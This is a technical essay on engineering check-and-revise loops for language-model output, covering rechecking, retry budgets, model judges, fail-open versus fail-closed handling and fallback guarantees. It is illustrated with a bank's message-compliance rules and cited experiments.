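The record catches regressions that a simple count would miss, such as a revision that fixes two new faults but restores an old one. It would not catch a violation that appears for the first time. In the workflow case, the model fixed violations of two rules but broke a third, so the number of broken rules fell from two to one and no old violation returned. A loop should therefore treat such a version as progress at most.

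Guo and colleagues report that their system intercepted 100% of the regressions the model introduced. That figure covers only damage that the system's fixed analysis can detect, so some accepted queries may still have failed to answer the user's question.

Prose is harder to compare than a database query because it has no standard parts. Code can list the words a revision removed and reject the revision if "not" is among them. This check would have saved the warning that returns are not guaranteed. But it would also wrongly reject a revision that changed the warning to "returns can fall", which means much the same thing. Comparing words therefore brings back some of the problems of proxy checks.

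### A separate test of meaning

The remaining option is to have a model judge compare the meaning of the two versions, but the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. If the bank asks whether the revision means the same as the draft, the correct answer is yes for "a return you can count on", which keeps the promise, and no for "aims to pay 5%", which removes it, so the bank would keep the bad repair and reject the good one.

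The bank needs to ask at least two questions about the revised message. The first is whether it promises a return, which the judge should answer without seeing the draft or the result of the check. The second is whether it gives the right fund, rate and period. For this question, the bank should supply its own records instead of the draft, which may contain errors or omissions, such as the missing period here. If the records store these details as fields, a model can extract them from the message and code can compare them, subject to the translation errors described earlier.

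The bank should use the judge's answer only to reject revisions, never to override a failed check. A judge that rejects good revisions will send more messages to staff, and one that misses the same problems as the reviser will accept the same disguised promises. The bank can measure both errors on a set of revisions that its staff have already marked. That set should include compliant drafts that the check wrongly failed, so that the bank can also measure how often the loop spoils a good message.

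## Rechecking, retrying and stopping

A revision can break a rule that the draft followed, as the workflow script showed, so the bank's loop reruns every check after each revision. The checks also have to run on the exact text that the customer will receive. If code appends the disclosure after the last recheck, a 35-word message could pass the check for C but reach the customer at 55 words. Translating the message or adding a greeting after the recheck would also leave the final text unchecked. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026), a study of coding agents, recommends running the checks once more on the version that the system has selected as final.

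A model judge makes rechecking less safe, because each new run could wrongly approve the text. If a judge misses a promise one time in ten, at random, and the model leaves the promise in all four versions, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The bank can reduce this risk by storing the judge's answer for each text and reusing it if the model returns the text unchanged.

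### Rules that undo each other

Two rules can make the loop alternate. Suppose the bank's model drafts a message of 35 words plus the disclosure, and then revises it three times:

| Version | Message | Disclosure | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 35 words | 20 words | 55 words | Fails C |
| Revision 1 | 35 words | 10 words | 45 words | Fails B |
| Revision 2 | 35 words | 20 words | 55 words | Fails C |
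| Revision 3 | 35 words | 10 words | 45 words | Fails B |

The model cuts the disclosure in half to meet the word limit, then puts the missing half back to meet rule B. It could satisfy both rules by cutting five words from the rest of the message, but a report that lists only the current failure doesn't indicate that fix.

Guo and colleagues describe the same cycle in the database query about order 33333. The query left out a table and used "order", a reserved word in the database language, as a table name without marking it as one. A loop that returned the database's error messages took three revisions and used 4,217 tokens, because each revision fixed one fault and brought back the other. Guo and colleagues' system used 799 tokens. It corrected the reserved word in code, without a model, and reported the missing table and how to connect it.

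A retry budget ends any such cycle, but only after wasting the remaining revisions. Handschuh and colleagues catalogue this loop as the Critique and Repair pattern, which also stops when the same error message comes back twice.

Their sample code compares each message only with the one before it, so it would not detect the bank's cycle, where the failures alternate between C and B. Comparing each revision with all earlier versions would detect the cycle at revision 2, which is identical to the draft. If the model changes a few other words each time, the loop has to compare the failures instead. It should compare their details as well as the rule names, because a message that shrinks from 80 words to 55 still fails C but may well pass after the next revision.

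### Which failures to retry

Critique and Repair separates six kinds of failure, because asking the model again is the right response to only some of them. The examples here apply the six to the bank:

| Failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | The reply opens with "Here is the revised message" | State the problem and ask again, up to a limit |
| Not grounded | The message gives a rate that is not in the bank's records | Reject the statement and give the reason |
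| Not allowed | The message offers a "guaranteed return" | Refuse it and give the model the reason on its next turn |
| Incomplete | The message omits the period for the 5% | Work out what is missing, and treat the answer as unknown |
| Failed call | The model does not answer in time | Stop and record the reason |
| Plausible but wrong | The message offers "a return you can count on" | Compare it with a source, or ask a second reader or a person |

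The fifth row shows a weakness in the bank's loop. When a check crashes, the loop treats the crash as a failure and sends the message back to the model for revision. Withholding the message is right, because it hasn't been tested, but rewriting it is pointless. The message may be fine, and new wording is unlikely to fix the check. The loop should rerun the check or stop.

A larger retry budget does nothing for the sixth kind, because such a message passes every check and the loop releases it at once.

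Handschuh and colleagues also forbid code from guessing at a correction, such as reading the German "ja" as "yes". Code may correct a reply without asking the model only when trusted facts determine the answer, as when it appends the bank's disclosure.

### Revising a text that is already right

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a system keeps revising. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, 30 faulty Python functions and made it revise each one three times, even if an earlier revision had already fixed the fault. With six kinds of feedback and five repetitions, this produced 900 trajectories, or sequences of revisions. In 150 of them, the model received a current trace before each revision, which is a report on the latest version with the test result and up to three failures:

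| | After revision 1 | After revision 2 | After revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct now | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Correct now or earlier | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

These percentages imply that the second revision gave four trajectories their first correct program but broke 26 programs that had been correct. A team that counted only whether the model ever found a correct program would see steady improvement.

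More rounds do not always make results worse. When the model received only "pass" or "fail", the share of correct programs stayed at 70.0% and then rose to 72.0%. Unlike this test, the bank's loop stops at the first pass, so it revises a compliant message only when a check wrongly flags it.

Stopping when the checks pass is much safer than letting the model decide when it has finished. Gao and colleagues replayed both stopping rules on the recorded trajectories. When the model only had to declare that it had finished, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. When the program also had to pass the tests that the model's feedback came from, 2.4% were wrong. The share of trajectories that ended with a correct, accepted program rose from 70.3% to 77.8%, because the loop no longer stopped early on wrong ones.

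### Outdated reports

A report can also be out of date. In another test, Gao and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, revise 27 correct programs five times each, starting from the original program every time. Four of the 135 revisions broke the program when the model had a current trace, compared with 34 when the trace came from an earlier, faulty version.

One program, a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, shows how this happens. The faulty version shifted letters by 12 places and the corrected version by 4. When the smaller model received the old report with the corrected program, it changed the 4 back to 12 in all five repetitions. The report's inputs and expected outputs were accurate, but the corrected program no longer had the failure it described.

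Giving the model any long, unhelpful report may cause part of the damage. Neutral text of the same length spoiled 17 of the 135, and the difference between 17 and 34 was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the smaller model, outdated traces spoiled 12 and current ones 5, also not a significant difference.

The bank's loop writes a new report after each recheck, so it avoids this problem as long as its steps run in order. A system that runs its checks in parallel, or keeps old reports in the conversation, can mix up the reports. Gao and colleagues' remedy is to store each report with a hash, a short code computed from the exact text the report describes. If the hash does not match the current text, the system does not revise from that report.

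### When another revision does harm

Whether another revision helps on average depends on how many texts are already right. Let q be the share that are correct now, α the chance that a revision corrects a wrong text, and β the chance that it spoils a correct one. After the revision, the share of correct texts is

q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α

Subtracting q gives the change:

(1 − q)α − qβ = α − q(α + β)

The change is negative when

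q > α / (α + β)

Suppose revision corrects half of the incorrect texts (α = 0.5) and spoils 5% of the correct ones (β = 0.05). Revising every text then helps only if the share already correct is below 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. If 800 of 1,000 texts are correct, revision corrects 100 and spoils 40, a net gain of 60. If 960 are correct, it corrects 20 and spoils 48, a net loss of 28.

The threshold is also the level at which repeated revision would eventually settle if α and β stayed constant. In practice, α tends to fall because revision fixes the easy faults first. In the code benchmark described earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 22% of the remaining failures in the first round of revision and 6% in the fourth. With β at 0.05, that drop would lower the threshold from 81% to 55%.

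The formula explains the fall from 82.0% to 67.3%. Between those two revisions, the model repaired about 4 of the 27 wrong programs and broke 26 of the 123 correct ones, so α was about 0.15 and β about 0.21. The threshold was therefore about 41%, half the 82.0% of programs that were already correct.

For the bank, q is the share of drafts sent for revision that are already compliant, which is one minus the check's precision. In the earlier example, 20 of 50 flagged drafts were compliant, so q was 40% and revision was well worth trying. After the move to a better model, about 21 of 24 flagged drafts were compliant, or 88%. If revision still corrected half the real violations but spoiled one compliant draft in five, the threshold would be 71%, and revision would spoil more drafts than it corrected. The bank would do better to improve the check or have staff read the flagged drafts first.

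The calculation gives equal weight to correcting a violation and spoiling a message. A bank that considers a broken promise worse than a lost detail should therefore revise somewhat more often than the formula implies.

### Keeping the last good version

A system can limit the damage by saving a good version and replacing it only with a better one. Gao and colleagues tested such a guard with the smaller model. A revision had to pass a further set of tests, or the system kept the last version that had passed. Without the guard, every readable revision replaced the previous program.

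In runs of up to three steps, the unguarded system broke 13 of 135 programs that were correct at the start, and the guarded system broke none. But the guarded system repaired only 93 of 135 faulty programs, while the unguarded one repaired 100. Fewer of the guarded system's runs ended with an accepted, correct program, 211 of 270 compared with 219. This is not strong evidence, because all 13 cases came from three programs and the guard did not meet the standard the team had set in advance.

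A guard's reliability depends on its tests. In a harder experiment on 24 real bugs, with a 32-billion-parameter model, the guarded system accepted nine programs in 144 runs, and six of them were wrong. The unguarded system accepted three, all correct. These numbers are very small, but they show that a version saved as "good" can still be wrong.

The bank's loop needs a different kind of saved version, because it releases any message that passes and so never holds a good one in reserve. What it can save is the version with the fewest failures, as the starting point for the next revision. Guo and colleagues' rule, that each accepted revision must have fewer violations than the last, limits the number of accepted revisions to the number of violations in the draft. Combined with a retry budget and a test for repeats, it gives this loop:

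```
best = model writes a draft
failures = every check that best fails
seen = [best]

repeat up to R times, while there are failures:
    new = model revises best, given failures and the last rejected attempt
    if new is in seen: leave the loop
    add new to seen
    new_failures = every check that new fails
    if new_failures is shorter than failures:
        best, failures = new, new_failures

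if there are no failures, release best
otherwise, hand over best and failures
```

In the alternating example, the first revision fails B instead of C. The number of failures hasn't dropped, so the loop keeps the original draft and reports to the model that cutting the disclosure broke rule B. That feedback directs the model toward shortening the rest of the message.

The same rule can also reject a useful revision. If a revision removes a promise but takes the message over 50 words, the loop discards it for replacing one failure with another, even though the next revision could easily have shortened the message. The model then has to remove the promise and stay within the limit in a single attempt.

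Agents that work through many dependent steps must decide how often to check and save their work. Checking more often adds overhead but reduces the work lost when a fault turns up. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the best interval between checks. In their tests with GPT-6 Astra, the formula predicted the best interval at every level of checking overhead they tried.

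### How retries select for misses

Retrying also changes which messages the bank sends. An attempt can truly comply and pass, with probability a, break the rule but slip past the check, with probability b, or fail the check, with probability c. Suppose the bank has 10,000 easy cases and 10,000 hard ones, with these probabilities:

| | Complies and passes (a) | Slips past the check (b) | Fails the check (c) |
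|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Hard case | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Only the failures go on to the next round, where round one is the draft:

| Round | Cases tried | New passes that comply | New passes that break the rule | Violations among new passes | Violations among all passes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 9,500 | 700 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 9,800 | 1,170 | 466 | 28% | 10% |
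| 3 | 8,164 | 463 | 406 | 47% | 12% |
| 4 | 7,295 | 369 | 365 | 50% | 14% |

The check and the model stay the same in every round, but the mix of remaining cases changes. By round three, 8,100 of the 8,164 remaining cases are hard, and a hard case that passes has an even chance of breaking the rule. If all the cases were alike, the share of violations among new passes would be the same in every round.

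If the check raises no false alarms, it catches a larger share of violations in the hard cases (90 of 95) than in the easy ones (8 of 10). Half the passes in the hard cases are still wrong because so few attempts comply. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the general rule from Bayes' theorem: a pass multiplies the odds that a text is correct by the chance that a correct text passes, divided by the chance that an incorrect one does. For hard cases, that factor is 19, which raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:1. For easy cases, the factor is only 5, but the odds start higher and rise from 9:1 to 45:1.

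The calculation assumes that a, b and c stay the same for a given case, whatever happened in earlier rounds. In real revisions, they change. A good violation report should raise a, as the tests of different reports suggest. A report that names only the forbidden words may raise b, because the model may disguise the promise instead of removing it. A model that repeats the same mistake raises c. The 47% is therefore an illustration, but the loop selects for hard cases whenever cases differ in difficulty and it retries only the failures.

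The bank in this example can also use the table to set its retry budget. Suppose that, to the bank, a compliant message has a value of 1, an unsent message 0, and a violation −k. Round two is then worthwhile only if k is below 1,170/466, or about 2.5, and round three only if k is below about 1.1. If k is 4, the bank should send the drafts that pass and revise none of the others.

### Resampling with imperfect verifiers

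Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this kind of selection in generated code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They drew 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and accepted the first that passed the original tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. The rate of wrong acceptances rose with the number of attempts. Their explanation is that most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a model, so the later attempts all went to hard ones.

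Stroebl and colleagues also set a penalty for wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but much slower for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference. These limits do not transfer directly to a repair loop, because they sampled new programs without giving the model any report, and the models are now old.

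Later work has made the theory more precise. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance that a system submits a correct answer within N attempts. In the notation used here, with the same assumption of independence, it is

a/(a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)ᴺ)

The first factor is an upper limit that more attempts cannot raise, about 98% for the easy cases and 50% for the hard ones. The second factor is the chance that some attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows.

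In this formula, more attempts never reduce success, because Iyengar treats a wrong answer and no answer as the same failure. Stroebl and colleagues arrive at low limits on attempts because they count a wrong answer as worse than no answer. A bank that can pass a message to its staff should also count a wrong answer as worse.

Iyengar's data also show that an average success rate can greatly overstate the benefit of retrying. Llama 3 8B's average success rate on 128 problems from a mathematics benchmark was 27% per attempt. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Calculating from each problem's own success rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

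Across 17 models, Iyengar found that wrong programs from better models passed HumanEval's original tests more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. Both can be true, because better models write far fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, 17% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. The bank should therefore measure its check's recall again after upgrading its model, since the check may miss a larger share of a better model's violations.

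Asking more judges does not reliably solve the problem either. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls. On one set of mathematics problems, the vote accepted slightly more correct answers, but it also accepted 53.4% of wrong answers instead of 50.7%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On a set of difficult science questions, however, the same vote raised the share of tasks with a correct submission by up to 4.8 percentage points.

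Iyengar's method estimates such rates from a small set of cases with known answers before choosing how many attempts to allow. The bank can do something similar by recording the round in which each message passed and having staff read a sample from every round. A single sample of all passing messages would be mostly first drafts and could hide the higher violation rate in later rounds. In the example above, 100 messages that passed in round one would contain about 7 violations, and 100 from round three would contain about 47.

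## Violations that cannot be repaired

When the retry budget runs out, the bank is left with a message that still fails at least one check. What it should do next depends on why no revision passed, and several different causes end this way:

| Cause | Example at the bank | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory rules | The disclosure grows to 60 words while the limit stays at 50 | The policy's owner changes a rule |
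| A false alarm that no honest rewrite removes | A customer asks about an old savings product called the Guaranteed Return Plan | A programmer corrects the check |
| Missing information | A customer with two funds asks what "my fund" pays | The bank asks her which one |
| A forbidden request | A customer wants written confirmation that her return is guaranteed | The bank declines |
| A model that cannot do the edit | The message stays at 70 words after every revision | Another model or a person makes the edit |
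| A failed call | The model does not answer | The code calls again, then stops |

To find the cause, the bank can ask an employee to write a reply from the same information the model had. If that reply passes, the problem lies with the model, and a second model may be worth trying. In the length tests described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B revised another model's drafts far more successfully than that model revised its own. If the employee has to look something up first, information was missing. If the reply follows the policy but fails a check, the failure is a false alarm. If nobody can write a reply that follows the policy and gives the customer what she asked for, either the rules conflict or the policy forbids the request.

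The Guaranteed Return Plan shows why some false alarms survive every revision. Any message that names the plan puts "guaranteed" next to "return", so the model can pass the check for A only by leaving out the name or changing it. The programmer can replace the exact name with a neutral word before the search:

```
def check_A(text):
    text = text.replace("Guaranteed Return Plan", "PLAN")
    return re.search(PROMISE, text, re.IGNORECASE) is None
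```

Exempting the exact name "Guaranteed Return Plan" is much safer than exempting negated or quoted phrases, because it excuses only one fixed string. "Your Guaranteed Return Plan has a guaranteed return" still fails the check because the second "guaranteed return" is not part of the name.

When a policy forbids granting a customer's request, a draft that grants it has to be replaced rather than edited. A reviser that tries to preserve the meaning of "Yes, your return is guaranteed" will either keep the promise or run out of attempts. The bank should give the reviser the customer's question and tell it to decline, or send the customer a prepared refusal.

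### Rules that contradict each other

Suppose the bank's lawyers lengthen the disclosure to 60 words. No message can then satisfy both B and C, because the disclosure alone is ten words over the limit. With a retry budget of 3, the bank pays to generate four versions of every message and sends none of them.

The log of a single message doesn't prove that the rules contradict each other. Its failures may alternate between B and C, but they did that earlier too, when the model only had to cut five words from the rest of the message. Simple arithmetic settles the question, and the bank can run it whenever someone edits the policy:

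```
assert len(DISCLOSURE.split()) + 10 <= 50, "No room for an answer"
```

This line stops the program if the disclosure leaves fewer than ten words for the answer. Rule C includes the disclosure in the word count, so leaving it out to avoid this problem would change the policy, and that decision belongs to the policy's owner.

Other rules are hard but not impossible to satisfy together. Elder and colleagues call this a soft conflict and give the example of writing at least 300 words without repeating any. They propose a conflict score that developers can calculate before and after adding an instruction to a prompt.

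To calculate it, they take each pair of instructions from a list, have a model answer the query with only those two, and use code to check the responses. For instructions i and j, let c(i, j) be the share of responses that break at least one of the two. The score for a list of k instructions is

(sum of c(i, j) over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j) / k

Their results for Llama 3.3 70B are in the table, with one row added by arithmetic:

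| Instructions in the list (k) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conflict score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| Score divided by (k − 1) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Correlation between score and compliance after revision | −0.79 | −0.63 | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.37 |

Elder and colleagues interpret the rising score as a sign that inherent conflicts explain part of the fall in compliance on longer lists. The added row makes this less convincing, because the average pair failed about 23% of the time at every length. A list of k instructions has k(k − 1) ordered pairs, but the formula divides by only k, so the score grows with the length of the list even if the pairs get no harder.

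Even that 23% may have little to do with conflict. When given two instructions at once, the model followed 88% of the instructions in its first drafts. If it missed each instruction independently 12% of the time, it would miss at least one in 1 − 0.88², or 23%, of responses. The average score is therefore about what one would expect if the instructions did not interfere with each other.

The correlations are more useful because they compare lists of the same length. Lists with higher scores had lower compliance, and the correlation was strong for lists of two instructions but weak for lists of ten. However, a list of instructions that are each difficult on their own would show the same pattern. Elder and colleagues suggest that the correlation weakens partly because comparing pairs misses conflicts among three rules, such as limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the words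 per sentence. The score does respond to real contradictions, since the average for ten instructions rose by 18% when they stopped screening these out.

The bank can get a clearer answer by also testing each rule alone. Suppose the model breaks B in 2% of drafts and C in 10% when each is the only rule. If the rules didn't conflict, about 12% of drafts would break at least one when the model is given both. If the real figure is 40%, the extra 28 points come from the combination, and a shorter disclosure or a higher word limit would probably help more than another revision.

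### What to do with the message

The bank can choose among several outcomes, each with its own cost. Guardrails AI, a company that makes a library of checks for model output, provides some of them as ready-made actions and lets programmers write the rest:

| Outcome | Guardrails AI action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the message | REFRAIN or EXCEPTION | The customer gets no answer |
| Make a fixed edit | FIX | The remaining text may be wrong or meaningless |
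| Drop the failing field | FILTER | The record is incomplete |
| Send an approved template | Custom code | The reply may not help |
| Ask a clarifying question | Custom code | The customer has to write again |
| Send it to a person | Custom code | Staff time and delay |
| Discard it, for training data | Custom code | The remaining data may be skewed |
| Release it and log the failure | NOOP | A violation may reach the customer |

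Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* shows the ready-made actions on a single example, the model output "damn you!", which fails a simple check for toxic language. REASK sends the output back to the model with an error message, which in this example lists two banned words although the output contains only one. FIX deletes the banned word and returns "you!".

The fixed edit removes the banned word but leaves a useless fragment, "You!". A combined action, FIX_REASK, would give the user the same fragment. It makes the fixed edit, runs the check again and asks the model for a revision only if the edited text fails. "You!" passes because it contains no banned word.

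Fixed edits work best when the violation is in the words themselves. According to Guardrails AI, not every check comes with a fixed edit, but its check for personal data returns an anonymised text. Masking a card number removes the private detail and usually leaves the sentence true. But deleting "guaranteed" from the bank's draft leaves the promise in place, because the violation is in the sentence's meaning.

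FILTER and REFRAIN both return an empty response for "damn you!". When the output has several fields, FILTER removes only the failing field, while REFRAIN withholds the whole output. If the bank's model fills in a rate, a period and a friendly comment, the bank can drop a failing comment without much harm, but dropping the period would leave a rate that the customer can't interpret.

NOOP returns "damn you!" unchanged and records the failure. This is a poor way to enforce an important rule but a good way to try out a new check. The bank could log the failures for a week and have staff read them to measure the check's precision before any false alarm blocks a message.

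According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, only NOOP and EXCEPTION support streaming, in which the user sees text while the model is still writing it. A bank that wants to repair or withhold whole chat replies therefore has to wait until the model finishes. The same page recommends switching from automatic fixes and retries to exceptions as an application becomes more complex. An exception returns control to the application, which can respond according to which check failed. This suits the bank because it needs a different response for each cause.

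The library also retries failed calls to a model, for example after a timeout or a lost connection, waiting longer each time, up to 60 seconds. It does the same when a reply has the wrong structure. Waiting makes sense when a server is overloaded, but a badly formatted reply needs a new request that describes the problem.

### Templates, questions and staff

When a message can't be repaired, the simplest thing to send the customer is an approved template. The bank's might read "We can't answer this by text message, so please call us", followed by the disclosure. The template complies only as long as the policy stays the same. If the policy required a 60-word disclosure, the template would break rule C too, and the bank would have nothing to send. The bank should rerun its checks on every template when the policy changes.

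If information is missing, the bank should ask for it instead of letting the model guess. Amazon's service does this for some findings, and Handschuh and colleagues give a worked example from university admissions. The system asks an applicant which master's programme she means, and she answers "the Master". A model judge decides that this does not answer the question, so the system uses the judge's reason to rephrase it. After two unsuccessful attempts, the system passes the case to an admissions officer. Without such a limit, it could keep asking indefinitely, just as it could keep making revisions that fail.

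In another of their examples, an officer decides the cases that the rules leave open. The rules decide two of three admission files. A model assesses the third and writes a reason, but the officer receives the model's view only as a note. If the model doesn't answer, the note records that. Handschuh and colleagues have run this design only as a demonstration. They recommend that a proper test report the share of cases passed to people, the accuracy on the rest and the cost per decided case.

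They also suggest turning recurring decisions into candidate rules. For example, if the bank's staff keep approving messages about the Guaranteed Return Plan, the programmer should add the exemption for the plan's name.

Whether human review is worth its cost depends on what share of unresolved messages actually break a rule. Suppose one in eight does, as was the case among flagged drafts after the bank moved to a better model. If the bank releases eight such messages, it sends one violation on average. Having staff read all eight is cheaper if a violation costs the bank more than eight readings do. A mild swear word may not cost that much, but a promised return could cost far more.

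### Failing open and failing closed

A system also needs a rule for what to do when a check returns no result. The bank's loop fails closed when a check crashes. Other systems fail open, meaning they carry on as if the check had passed, and some products do so by default. In the default mode of OpenAI's guardrails library, called "Fail-Safe Mode", a check that cannot run is treated as having found nothing. The opposite setting, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an exception.

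Mend's *Error handling* describes a similar default in another vendor's guardrails. When a check fails to run, the result records the failure but does not count it as a violation, so the request can continue. An application that does not look for that record will send the message unchecked.

Failing open keeps a service running during an outage, which may be the right choice when a delay does more harm than a violation. But people might not notice that a check has failed. If the check for rule A crashed on every message, the bank's log would show no promises, even if some messages contained them.

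Handschuh and colleagues' Fail-Safe Union gives a precise way to fail closed when several checks and models judge the same case. The designer ranks the possible outcomes by strictness. For a payment, these might be release, hold and block. Each source gives a verdict, and the strictest one decides. A source that gives no answer, or an answer outside the list, counts as "hold":

```
RANK = {"release": 0, "hold": 1, "block": 2}

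def strictest(verdicts):
    usable = [v if v in RANK else "hold" for v in verdicts.values()]
    return max(usable, key=RANK.get)

strictest({"rules": "release", "model": None})   # "hold"
```

In one example, the rules hold any payment above 5,000 francs and block payments to listed accounts. The model reads the stated purpose, such as "Urgent: transfer today, the CEO approved it by phone, do not call back". Rules about amounts cannot detect the pressure in that sentence. Neither the rules nor the model can overrule a warning from the other, so adding another check can only make the outcome stricter. The program also records which check decided the outcome, so the reviewer knows why the payment was held.

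Every source of verdicts, including the rules, needs a cautious default for cases it does not decide. Handschuh and colleagues advise adding one to the rules wherever information may be incomplete. Their sample program holds a payment if the model does not answer, but its rules give no verdict on a payment with no amount.

They also describe a looser version, the rule floor, in which the rules decide alone if the model fails, and the outcome includes a note that the model was absent. This suits a service for which holding everything during an outage would do more harm than letting through the violations that the rules miss. It would work for the bank's rules B and C, which have exact checks, but it would leave rule D unchecked, because only a model judge tests for personal advice.

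Handschuh and colleagues advise against the strict version when the cautious outcome is itself harmful, such as withholding an emergency call. They also advise against it when errors in both directions are about equally harmful.

### The invoice test

In the invoice test mentioned earlier, an agent with an 8-billion-parameter model combined its sources in this way. The table adds the separate results for the earlier blind set, from before the team added some of its checks. The last row is a calculation that assumes the model and the code missed invoices independently:

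| | Wrongly paid, of 300 | Wrongly paid on the earlier blind set, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 178 | 337 |
| Code checks alone | 89 | 174 |
| Strict union | 0 | 29 |
| Expected if the misses were independent | 53 | 98 |

In both sets, combining the model's and the code's flags let through far fewer bad invoices than expected if they missed invoices independently, so the two must have tended to miss different invoices.

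The blind set is probably the better guide to new cases. The 95% confidence interval for the perfect score runs from 0 to 1.3%, but the union wrongly paid 4.8% of the blind set. The interval accounts for chance variation among similar invoices but not for kinds of fraud the checks' authors hadn't thought of.

The union held 7 of 200 legitimate invoices in a test where most of the invoices were bad. Legitimate invoices would make up a larger share of those held at a company that receives few bad ones. If only 100 of a company's 10,000 invoices were bad, the union would hold about 350 legitimate invoices at the same rate, and staff would have to clear three or four good invoices for every bad one.

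As with the redaction figures, Handschuh and colleagues did not rerun the test, so the results are weak evidence for any particular system. They checked their own sample program only with recorded model answers.

### Discarded training data

A team that makes training data can discard an unresolved record without disappointing a customer. Losing one record hardly matters, but the discarded records are rarely a random sample of the data.

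Suppose the 10,000 easy and 10,000 hard cases from the retry example are requests for training records, with the same chances of passing. After one attempt, 9,200 easy records and 1,000 hard ones pass, so hard records make up 10% of those that pass, compared with 50% of the requests. After four attempts, nearly all the easy records and 3,439 hard ones have passed, and the hard share is 26%. Retrying reduces the skew but does not remove it, and it also lets in more bad records, as the earlier example showed.

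*ToolLoop* tries to limit the skew by building each example in stages. It chooses the software functions for the example, then writes a user's request that needs them, and finally writes the function calls. If a later stage fails, a model repairs the request or the calls but keeps the same functions. The system discards a combination of functions only after three retries at the same stage, so difficult combinations get several chances. *ToolLoop* reports that most correctable errors needed only one or two retries, and that samples that needed more retries often had faults in their meaning that further attempts were unlikely to fix. A higher limit would therefore probably save few of them.

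Recording why each item failed can show what kind of material is being discarded. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *CAM-Bench*, a test set for models, by turning textbook exercises in applied mathematics into statements for Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They also had to choose between repairing and discarding items. A model judge compared each rewritten exercise with the original and marked it "accept", "revise" or "hold".

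Of 1,550 exercises, the judge accepted 410, marked 211 for revision and held 929. The reasons for the holds were:

| Reason for the hold | Exercises |
|---|---|
| It depends on a theorem, formula or other text that the system had not recovered | 351 |
| Its wording or task does not suit Lean, such as "sketch" or "describe" | 512 |
| The system could not read the judge's reply | 66 |

Long and colleagues excluded the 351 held exercises with missing text unless they could recover the text from a verified source, rather than let a model invent it. The other 578 held exercises and the 211 marked for revision went through repair and a new review. The judge then accepted 338 of the 578 (58%) and 93 of the 211 (44%), which raised the usable share from 26.5% to 54.3%. Repair therefore succeeded more often on the held exercises than on the ones marked as repairable. Discarding every held exercise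 at the first review would have lost 338 usable exercises.

Of the 709 exercises that never passed, the judge held 373 at one of the two reviews because they depended on text that the system had not recovered. *CAM-Bench* is meant to test mathematics that relies on definitions and results from the surrounding textbook, so these losses probably removed some of the exercises best suited to that purpose. Another 80 exercises were held because the system still could not read the judge's reply at the second review. These holds don't show that the exercises were faulty, and running the judge again might have saved some of them.

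## What the combination can and cannot guarantee

Once the bank has a fallback for unresolved messages, it can guarantee one thing about everything it sends, however bad the model is. Let K stand for the checks for rules A, B and C run together, so that a text passes K only if it passes all three. The bank's template, "We can't answer this by text message, so please call us" plus the disclosure, passes K. The guarantee is:

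*If the bank sends the model's text only when that text passes K, and otherwise sends a fallback that passes K, then every text it sends passes K.*

Any text that a customer receives passes K, because it is either the model's text, which has just passed K, or the fallback, which passed K when the bank tested it. The fallback still passes because K always gives the same result for the same text.

The proof does not depend on the model. A reviser that wrote random words would make the bank send the fallback more often, but it could never make the bank send a text that fails K. The proof does require K to give the same result every time it checks the same text, so K can't include a model judge for rule D, which might pass the fallback one day and fail it the next.

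### Conditions on the surrounding code

The bank no longer has to trust the model on this point, but it does have to trust K and a few lines around it:

```
def send(text):
    try:
        ok = K(text) is True
    except Exception:
        ok = False
    deliver(text if ok else FALLBACK)
```

The guarantee holds under four conditions, and breaking any one of them voids it:

| Condition | How the bank could break it | What a customer could receive |
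|---|---|---|
| K runs last | The loop revises the text once more after the final check | A revision that K never tested |
| Nothing edits the text afterwards | The text-message service cuts messages at 160 characters | Half a disclosure |
| Every exit goes through K | A separate program sends payment reminders | Any text at all |
| Errors count as failures | The code withholds a text only if K returns False, and K returns nothing | A text with no result |

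A small slip in the loop is enough to break the condition that K runs last:

```
for i in range(R):
    if K(text): break
    text = revise(text)
deliver(text)
```

With R at 3, this code tests three versions and can deliver a fourth that it never tested.

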